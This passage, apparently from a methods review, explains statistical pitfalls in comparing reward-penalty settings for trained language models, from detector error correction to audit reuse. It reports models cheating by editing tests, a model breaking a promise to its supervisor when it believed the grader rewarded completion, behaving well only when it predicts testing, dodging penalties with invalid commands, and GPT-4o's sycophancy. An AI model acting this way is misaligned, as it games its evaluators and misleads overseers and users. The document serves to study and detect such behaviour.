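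For arm A, the correction gives (0.196 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 20%. For arm B, it gives (0.134 − 0.02) / 0.38, or 30%. But if the experimenter measures recall only in arm A and uses the same 0.9 for arm B, the corrected rate for B is 0.114 / 0.88, or 13%. B then still appears to have a lower rate than A, although its rate is actually higher. Edwards and colleagues therefore apply the formula within each group, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity, unless there is reason to assume that the errors are equal.

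Using one set of error rates for both arms saves on expensive labels, but it assumes that the evaluator's error rates are the same in each, which is especially doubtful in a penalty test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to language models that judge other models' answers. They show that it works even if the labelled sample and the test set contain different shares of correct answers, as long as the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on the same assumption of equal rates to correct a classifier's labels on 65,704 pairs, and lists it as a limitation.

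*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which correcting two models with shared error rates made the comparison between them worse. On a set of biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of a judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared labelled sample put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. The correction divides by s − f, which was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and the real ones.

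Finding no significant difference in the evaluator's errors between arms doesn't make it safe to share labels. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in s − f between the two models included zero. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in s − f as necessary for sharing labels, but not sufficient.

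### Drawing a labelled sample in each arm

To estimate an arm's error rates, the experimenter has people label a random sample of its outputs. For the two arms above, 500 labels per arm would give these counts on average.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats that the detector flags | 90 | 60 |
| Cheats that it misses | 10 | 90 |
| Honest answers that it flags | 8 | 7 |
| Honest answers that it doesn't flag | 392 | 343 |

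The detector catches 90 of 100 cheats in arm A (90% recall) and 60 of 150 in arm B (40%). The outputs used to measure recall should come from the checkpoints under comparison and, where possible, answer the same prompts in both arms. Each training run should contribute equally, because a detector may catch the cheats from one seed and miss those from another.

The sample has to include outputs that the detector did not flag. A team that checks only the flagged outputs would find that 92% of the flags are correct in arm A and 90% in arm B, and might conclude that the detector works equally well in both. The team would miss the 90 cheats among arm B's 433 unflagged outputs. Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem when building their dataset. They used a quick screen to decide which answers needed labels, and treated the rest as free of cheating. When they checked a random sample of 1,000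 unlabeled answers from one version of the task, they found 104 attempts to cheat.

A random sample contains few instances of cheating when cheating is rare, as it may be under a heavy penalty. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives an example from software that identifies patients with a disease from their medical records. If 2% of patients have the disease, 500 random records include about 10 true cases. If the software catches 9 of those 10, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 60% to almost 100%.

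One remedy is to label a larger share of the flagged outputs, where cheats are more common. The experimenter then has to weight the results by how common flagged and unflagged outputs are. If she labels 250 of each in arm B, she would find about 224 cheats among the flagged outputs and 52 among the unflagged ones. Without weights, the estimated recall would be 81% instead of 40%. In arm B, this design would also waste labels, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the unflagged outputs. The design helps when cheating is rare and the detector catches most of it.

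Error rates from a sample that concentrates on hard cases also don't apply to the whole arm. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.669 on 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones, compared with 0.916 on the balanced sample. Hard cases are still useful for finding faults in a detector.

### How many labels are enough?

When the labelled sample is drawn at random from the arm itself, *prediction-powered inference* is usually more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. It takes the measured rate over all outputs, adds the share of missed cheats in the labelled sample and subtracts the share of false alarms. For arm B, that is 13.4% + 90/500 − 7/500, or 30%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its variance is smaller than that of the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It needs labels from the same mix of outputs,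 which is why Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for reusing labels.

The variance formulas from these papers give the following standard errors, in percentage points, for 500 labels per arm if the detector has also scored a very large number of unlabelled outputs.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Difference between arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, ignoring the detector | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
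| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In arm B, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than counting the cheats among the 500 labels. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they estimated the error rates of seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For all seven, human labels alone would have been more precise than the corrected verdicts.

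These standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels. With 50 labels per arm, the standard error of the difference under prediction-powered inference would be 6.4 points, too large to detect a true gap of 10 reliably. Crayton applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with 48 labels per condition and estimated one prompt's effect at 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling all 300 matched cases in both conditions gave an estimate of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. None of these figures accounts for variation between training runs, which more labels can't reduce.

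A small sample of honest answers can be just as damaging when the behaviour is rare. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the earlier study.

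The correction can also return impossible values, which means that the measured rate doesn't fit the assumed error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates fell below zero when the false-alarm rate depended on three labels. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores exceeded 100%. For 28 of those, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, which random error in a small sample can't explain. Cutting such values off at 0% or 100% makes them look reasonable without fixing the error rates.

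The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot account for missed cases when a detector flags nothing, because with a measured rate of zero the formula gives zero or less, whatever the detector's recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with automated transaction agents in which a language-model judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. An arm under a heavy penalty could also have no flagged outputs, and only labels on its unflagged outputs would show whether the cheating had stopped.

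### When human labellers miss the same cheats

The example so far has assumed that the human labels are correct. Suppose instead that people recognise every cheat the detector flags but only half of those it misses. In the 500 labelled outputs from each arm, they would count 95 cheats in arm A and 105 in arm B. The corrected rates would be 19% and 21%, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear to be 2. Collecting more labels of the same kind would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

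Agreement between labellers can't rule out an evaluator that errs more often in one arm. Crayton's two reference raters, both language models, agreed on 94 of 96 responses, but they would also agree wherever they made the same mistake. Some shared mistakes can be prevented. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict. Labellers should see neither the detector's score nor the arm that an output came from.

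A better check uses evidence that neither the labellers nor the detector relied on. For programming tasks, the experimenter can run hidden tests on the answer or compare the files before and after. She can also mix known cheats into the labelling queue and count how many the labellers find. If they find 60%, she knows their labels understate cheating, though planted cheats may be easier to spot than those that remain after training.

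*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* introduces statistical methods for cases where no measurement is fully reliable. These methods typically infer each test's error rates from how often several tests agree. The simplest versions assume that the tests err independently given the true answer, which is false if people and the detector tend to miss the same outputs. Adding a third test helps only if it errs on different outputs.

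When no trustworthy labels are available, Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the correction over a range of plausible error rates. If arm B's measured cheating rate is 13.4% and the false alarm rate is 2%, B's true rate is 13% at a recall of 0.9, 17% at 0.7, and 24% at 0.5. If arm A's true rate is 20%, B cheats less than A only if the detector's recall in B is above 0.59. An experimenter who can't rule out a lower recall can't justify choosing B's penalty based on its lower measured rate.

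## Does choosing the coefficient by a score optimise that score again?

In the outer loop, the experimenter keeps the λ with the highest score, which optimises that score again. Choosing among perhaps ten options is a much weaker optimisation than training, but it also favours errors that raise the score. An arm can win because its policies are good or because its measured score happens to be too high.

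### The best of ten equal coefficients

Suppose ten values of λ produce equally good policies, and each arm's average score has a standard error of 2 points. The measured scores will still differ by chance, so an experimenter who reports the highest one as the winner's performance will overstate that performance by about 3.1 points on average.

Patterson and colleagues call this *maximisation bias*. They point out that a researcher can report higher and higher performance for an unchanged algorithm just by testing more settings. With a standard error of 2 points, the bias grows as follows.

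| Equal coefficients tested | Average excess in the highest score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

Noise can also give a worse λ the highest score. If one λ is truly 3 points better than nine others that are equally good, it gets the highest measured score only about half the time, though it ranks in the top three about 80% of the time.

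The winner's score can be inflated without the choice doing any harm, as happens when all ten coefficients are equally good. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often the choice itself goes wrong. They re-analysed hyperparameter searches in supervised learning and compared each search's final choice with the settings that had led earlier in the same search. Excluding searches in which tuning achieved almost nothing, no earlier leader was truly better in about 60% of searches, and the final choice was worse than the first setting tried in about 10%. The problem was nearly absent in one collection of searches and affected more than half of the searches in two others. Reinforcement learning adds variation between training runs, so a choice based on a few runs per λ is probably at least as risky.

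### Checking the winner

The simplest remedy is to train again with the chosen λ on new seeds and report only the new scores. The luck that helped λ get chosen doesn't affect the new runs, so their average is an unbiased estimate of that λ's expected score. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing because the best settings can depend strongly on the tuning seeds. They also found that papers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning and which for testing.

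The control needs new runs too, since its first score tends to be slightly too low if it lost the first round. New test prompts are also worthwhile, because new seeds on the same prompts would preserve any advantage an arm had from prompts that happened to suit it.

Patterson and colleagues see two drawbacks. The procedure discards the first-round runs, and it gives a precise estimate for a λ that may not be the best. In the example above, where one λ is 3 points better, the experimenter would rerun the wrong λ about half the time. Rerunning the top three instead makes it much more likely that the best is included. Choosing among the three by their new scores reintroduces some bias, but if the new standard error is 1 point, that bias is at most about 0.8 points.

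Patterson and colleagues also suggest using the existing runs to see how uncertain the choice is. The experimenter draws a random sample of each arm's runs, with repeats allowed, picks the λ with the highest average, and does this many times. If the winning λ changes often, the data don't support a firm choice. The winning averages are still selected for being high, so this doesn't replace new runs.

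Another remedy is to *shrink* the scores towards their overall average. If the true differences between arms have variance τ² and the measurement errors have variance σ², the best estimate of an arm's distance from the average is

measured distance × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose the ten measured scores have a variance of 6.25, and measurement error accounts for 4 of it. The variance of the true differences, τ², is then about 2.25, and the multiplier is 2.25/6.25 = 0.36. A winner that measured 4 points above the average is probably only about 1.4 points truly above it. Ten arms give only a rough estimate of τ², but correcting the winner's score with it is still better than leaving the score uncorrected.

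Shrinking changes the ranking only when some arms have more runs than others. With τ = 2, an arm 4 points above average with a standard error of 4 shrinks to 0.8, while an arm 3 points above average with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 1.5.

A third approach uses the order of the coefficients. The experimenter fits a smooth curve to the results for all values of λ, as medical researchers often fit a *dose-response curve* when they test several doses of a drug. This reduces the overestimate because every arm's data help to estimate every point on the curve. When ten equally good coefficients are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the top of a fitted quadratic curve is about 1.2 points too high, compared with 3.1 for the highest single arm.

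The curve has to suit the data. Eimer and colleagues found that performance changed fairly gradually as they varied three settings of a standard algorithm, including the coefficient on a bonus for random behaviour. Penalties on cheating can instead produce a sudden jump, like the one Jiang and colleagues found between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, which a quadratic would smooth out.

All these methods require the experimenter to fix the rule for choosing λ before she sees the results. The rule should specify the score, the checkpoint, the prompts and the smallest gain that justifies a change. For example, she might keep the current λ unless the top of the fitted curve beats it by at least 2 points. If she compares ten coefficients on three metrics and then decides which metric matters, there are up to thirty chances for noise to produce a high score. If the errors are independent, this raises the excess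 from 3.1 points to 4.1.

### When the selection evaluator shares the training evaluator's biases

More runs can't correct an error that is the same in every run. Suppose the training evaluator overrates confident answers, and a weaker KL penalty lets the policy exploit this more. Suppose also that the coefficient is selected using a different evaluator, which overrates confident answers 70% as much.

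| β | True score | Excess in the training evaluator's score | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 2 | 61.4 |
| 0.05 | 62 | 5 | 65.5 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 14 | 66.8 |

The selection evaluator gives the highest score to β = 0.01, which has the worst policy. A thousand runs per arm would only make the estimate of 66.8 more precise. In this example, choosing by the selection evaluator's score gives the wrong β whenever that evaluator shares more than 56% of the training evaluator's bias. Evaluators that share this bias tend to give weak penalties higher scores because the policies in those arms have moved furthest towards what the training evaluator overrates.

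*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this pattern. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter chatbot using reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Both reward models had learned from pairs of answers ranked by OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers varied β, having tried values from 0.01 to 0.05 in pilot experiments, and tested the results on eleven benchmarks. One of these, AlpacaEval 2, measures how often GPT-4 prefers the chatbot's answers.

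The AlpacaEval 2 score was highest at the lowest β, so anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked the weakest penalty, even though accuracy on school mathematics problems fell substantially. With the smaller reward model, average performance across the benchmarks also dropped sharply as β shrank. A weak penalty did less harm with the larger reward model, and Ivison and colleagues used β = 0.0325 for the larger model and 0.05 for the smaller one.

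Ivison and colleagues attribute the high score to the training and the test both depending on GPT-4's preferences. That is plausible, but the sweep can't rule out that the model really did improve at conversation at the expense of mathematics. Ratings of the same answers by people, or by a judge unconnected to GPT-4, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Choosing when to stop training had the same problem. In a longer run, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout three passes over the training prompts, but scores on a test of following precise instructions peaked after half a pass, and mathematics scores peaked after one. Ivison and colleagues warn against relying only on benchmarks judged by a language model.

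### Keeping training, selection and audit apart

A penalty test therefore needs separate evaluators for training, selection and the audit. They are independent enough if, among answers of the same true quality, an error by one doesn't make an error by another more likely. Giving them different names or prompts doesn't ensure this. The evaluators' scores should still correlate, because they should all rate good answers highly.

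An experimenter can use a labelled sample to test whether a selection judge shares the training evaluator's errors. Suppose the judge passes 10% of all bad answers, but 60% of the bad answers that the evaluator passed. Training makes those answers more common, so 60% is the relevant error rate.

Two evaluators can share errors because they come from the same base model, were trained on the same labels or follow the same written instructions. Two test suites can also omit the same unusual input. Independence is easier to achieve with different kinds of evidence, for example a reward model for training, hidden tests for selection, and a file comparison with human review for the audit. People and programs may still miss the same cheats, so the labelled sample remains necessary.

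High accuracy on a standard test set isn't enough to qualify an evaluator for any of these roles. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of randomly reversed labels. They treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies, then optimised policies against the proxies. More accurate proxies generally gave better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when a proxy picked the best of several answers and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different true quality.

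The choice of answers in the test set also affected how well accuracy predicted the result. For reinforcement learning, comparisons between very good and middling answers were the most informative, probably because a trained policy mostly writes good ones. Wen and colleagues introduced errors by reversing labels at random, so the experiment may understate the problems caused by errors that follow a pattern. This is another reason to check evaluators on answers from the arms being compared.

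### How repeated use wears out an audit

An audit evaluator loses its independence when people act on its results. If a policy fails the audit and the team responds by changing λ, the audit has influenced the choice of the next λ. Suppose every policy the team trains is bad, and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the team keeps trying new values of λ until a policy passes, it has a 65% chance of approving a bad policy within ten attempts.

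Statisticians have studied this problem for *holdout* data, which an analyst sets aside to check conclusions drawn from other data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 possible predictors. The labels were random, so no method could be right more than half the time. The analyst kept predictors that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them. The classifier appeared over 63% accurate on the holdout because the analyst had also used the holdout to choose the predictors.

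Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, is a program that answers the analyst's questions without giving direct access to the holdout. For each question, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the holdout average is close to it. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

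Dwork and colleagues prove that the holdout size this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but much faster with the budget, roughly as its square root. Confirming a result therefore uses up little of the holdout's value, while each surprise uses up more. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, although it used smaller tolerances than the proof allows.

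A team testing penalties could divide its audit prompts into an open set and a locked set. It could score policies on the open set as often as it liked, while a program reported only whether the locked-set score was within, say, 4 points of the open-set score. This protects against choosing a λ that happens to suit one sample of prompts, but not against bias in the evaluator, because a judge that overrates confident answers will overrate them on the locked prompts too.

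*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler rule, designed for machine-learning competition leaderboards. The organiser releases a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the organiser releases every score, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times as large for 1,000 submissions as for 10. Under the Ladder, the corresponding bound grows by a factor of only about 1.4.

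These are worst cases, in which someone exploits every released score. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the real Kaggle competition they examined, and Schneider and colleagues cite a larger study of Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues with a similar result. Checking an audit score a few times during a sweep of ten coefficients is unlikely to cause much overfitting. An automated search that tries hundreds of rewards and adjusts each one based on the previous score is closer to the worst case. In either case, the team should record every use of the audit evaluator and what they changed afterwards.

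### Models that act on what they think is graded

An audit can lose its independence because of the policy, as well as because of the evaluators or the people who use them. If a model has learned to work out what a grader rewards and produce it, it may do the same for a grader that was not used in training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In one hand-picked example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

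When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader, using invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies do what they believe the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

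They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

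A test with harmless matters of coding style makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better. Over four checkpoints, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set those other authorities against one another.

A model like the late checkpoint could pass a new audit without being honest in general. Even if the audit evaluator shares no data or errors with the training evaluator, it might measure only how the model behaves when it predicts that its honesty will be graded. Hidden tests don't fully solve this, since a model may behave well only when it predicts that it is being tested.

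The effect could also differ between arms. Højmark and colleagues tested a model that Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had trained on programming tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. On one style choice, its tendency to side with the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second model family, the figures were 15 points for the trained model and 2 for the original. If a weak penalty allows more cheating in training, the policies in that arm may adapt more readily to an audit, and the audit would overstate the weak penalty's performance most. Nobody has tested this across penalty strengths.

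The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but models sometimes recognise that as a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

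Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training as well as after release in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's website. In a penalty test, that would mean making the same pair of altered copies from each arm's policies and comparing the gap between the copies across arms. An arm with a good audit score but a large gap needs further evidence from situations in which the model has no sign that anyone is grading it.

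## What happens when users' reactions are both the reward and the test result?

A company can train a chatbot on its users' reactions and then use the same reactions to choose between versions. Any error in that measure then affects both steps. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published account of such a case, a three-arm test on Meta's chatbot, Meta AI.

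Users of Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. Han and colleagues collected a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three used reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The heart weight multiplies a bonus rather than a penalty, but the experiment has the same form as a penalty sweep. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so the heart weight determines how much the heart prompts count relative to the other two sets.

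Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

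### Why the heart count could not reveal the fault

The rate of heart reactions rose with each increase in the weight, so it didn't show where to stop. An experimenter who looked only at hearts would choose the weight of 0.3 and probably try a higher one next.

As the "bye" row shows, training on hearts favoured farewells, including premature ones. This happened because people often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one. When one user typed gibberish, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye again and again. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The test counted every heart given for a needless farewell as an improvement.

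Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies and counting the word "bye". They report visible reward hacking only at the 0.3 setting, where the farewells became repetitive. But farewells had already nearly tripled at 0.1. The 0.1 setting showed more than half of the total increase in farewells but only about a third of the gain in hearts, so it was not clearly a safe setting.

The farewells probably account for little of the gain in hearts. If a farewell earns twice the average number of hearts, the extra farewells at 0.3 would raise the heart rate by about 2%, compared with the total increase of 28%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to tone, since the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A cheerful tone may be a real improvement for some of these users or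 just a more acceptable way to collect hearts, and the heart count can't distinguish the two.

The helpfulness score is better evidence of a drawback. Han and colleagues report that it fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because scores from this kind of reward model have no natural zero. The differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points are more informative. If the scores are on the reward model's original scale, a gap of 0.25 on a prompt means the model gives the baseline's reply about a 56% chance of being preferred. Helpfulness and safety were both training rewards in all three arms, so neither score is an independent check.

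### The correlation of 0.95

Han and colleagues had earlier checked the heart predictor on ten versions of the chatbot. The predictor's average score for each version over 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in that version's A/B test. The researchers conclude that Meta can predict, for any new model, whether it will raise or lower the rate of hearts.

With ten versions, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, and it would be wider if successive versions resembled one another. More importantly, nobody had trained those ten versions to raise the predictor's score. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, average speed also correlated with commuting time until they optimised for speed.

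The two heart-trained arms are a more relevant check. Their predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, compared with live gains of 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall within the 95% intervals for the live gains, so the predictor seems to have remained usable at these weights. It correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. The farewells showed a different gap, between hearts and conversation quality, which an A/B test that counts hearts can't measure.

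In a later project at Meta, the reward model itself stopped predicting the live result. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained it mainly on a reward model of annotators' preferences and tested it on how much people used it over seven days. On user conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for the successful versions. Yet the share of days on which people used the chatbot hardly changed, and use per active user fell by 2.9%.

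The A/B test could reveal this failure because it measured a different outcome from the reward. There had also been a sign of trouble in a second comparison, on internal conversations, where the twelfth version won only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the win rate below 65%. That limit is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it comes largely from one failed version.

Nie and colleagues also built models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would continue the conversation, but judged them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, and to skip it after a useful clarifying question. The team uses the predictions only to help rank candidate answers for another stage of training.

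### A million prompts are not a million users

Meta randomised users, but Han and colleagues calculated significance as if every prompt were an independent trial. A million prompts would produce about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, about 1,097 in the 0.1 arm and about 1,280 in the 0.3 arm. On this basis, the gain at 0.1 has a p-value of 0.034 and a 95% interval from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the gain at 0.3 has a p-value of about four in a billion.

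Prompts from the same user are not independent, since some people give hearts freely and most probably never do. If each user sends m prompts, and the outcomes of two prompts from one user have correlation ρ, the true variance of the heart rate exceeds the calculated one by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. With ten prompts per user and a correlation of only 0.02, it is 1.18. That is enough to make the 9.7% gain at 0.1 non-significant, since its p-value passes 0.05 at a factor of 1.17. The 28% gain at 0.3 would remain significant up to a factor of almost 9, so clustering is unlikely to explain it. The evidence for the 9.7% gain is weak, because even without clustering its p-value is above the 0.025 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for two comparisons requires.

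The remedy is to treat each user as one unit. The analyst totals each user's hearts and prompts, then resamples whole users many times to see how much the difference between arms varies. Nie and colleagues calculate their engagement measures from totals for each user. One of these measures averages use over only the people who used the chatbot during the week, so a version that drove casual users away could score higher. Nie and colleagues report it beside a measure that includes everyone.

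Analysing by user doesn't account for the variation between training runs, and Han and colleagues report no repeated runs at any weight. A higher weight on hearts still very likely produces more hearts, because training rewards them directly and the gains increase with the weight. The 28% figure is a much less certain estimate of the weight's effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced anger and doubt. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

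According to OpenAI's longer account of the episode, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

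The A/B test before launch measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and its results were good. Drawing on interviews for the *New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidates on users, and that the standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Users' approval had therefore helped both to train HH and to select it.

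People who examined the model's behaviour were less satisfied. Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, though they weren't specifically checking for sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It released the model because users had liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

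The choice of control may have hidden part of the problem. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI returned to a version from March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among those updates. If that version was the control in the A/B test, the test could measure only how much worse HH was, not any fault the two versions shared.

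OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. A threshold could explain how such changes fail together. Suppose flattery lowers a model's primary reward by 1 point, and three separate changes each add 0.4 points of reward for flattery. With any one change, flattery still loses 0.6 points overall, so training discourages it, but with all three it gains 0.2 points. Testing each change separately would miss this, but a factorial design could find it if sycophancy was one of the measured outcomes.

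In this episode, OpenAI changed several things at once and published no reward weights, so nobody outside the company can say whether a lower weight on thumbs ratings would have been safe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits the company's account, but neither source describes an experiment that varied only that weight.

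OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more influence and to consider an early trial with volunteers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in training its next main model, the company scored each response for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

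Measuring sycophancy in the live test is a clear improvement on measuring approval alone, but the sycophancy score is now also a training target. If the same scorer supplied both the reward and the live figures, the figures could miss any flattery that the scorer doesn't recognise. Having people label a sample of replies from each arm would show whether the scorer misses more flattery in the new model.

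### The case for using reactions anyway

Removing users' reactions from training would have drawbacks. Expert annotators follow a company's guidelines, which may not match what users want. This mismatch is Han and colleagues' main argument for using reactions. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, partly because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Direct reactions may also be harder to exploit than a model's prediction of them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two as rewards for a video recommendation system. Training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. The difference is small, and watch time wasn't an independent outcome because the feedback signal already took it into account.

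Programmers' reactions may be more informative than a heart from a chatbot user, because broken code causes them trouble. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users need to get something done, and that each attempt works like a bug report.

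Cursor's own examples show why someone has to look for such reports. The training process had discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the model was making fewer edits over time and changed the reward. The share of edits that survive might not have revealed this problem, since a model can raise that share by avoiding difficult edits. Cursor would also need to track how many tasks the model completes.

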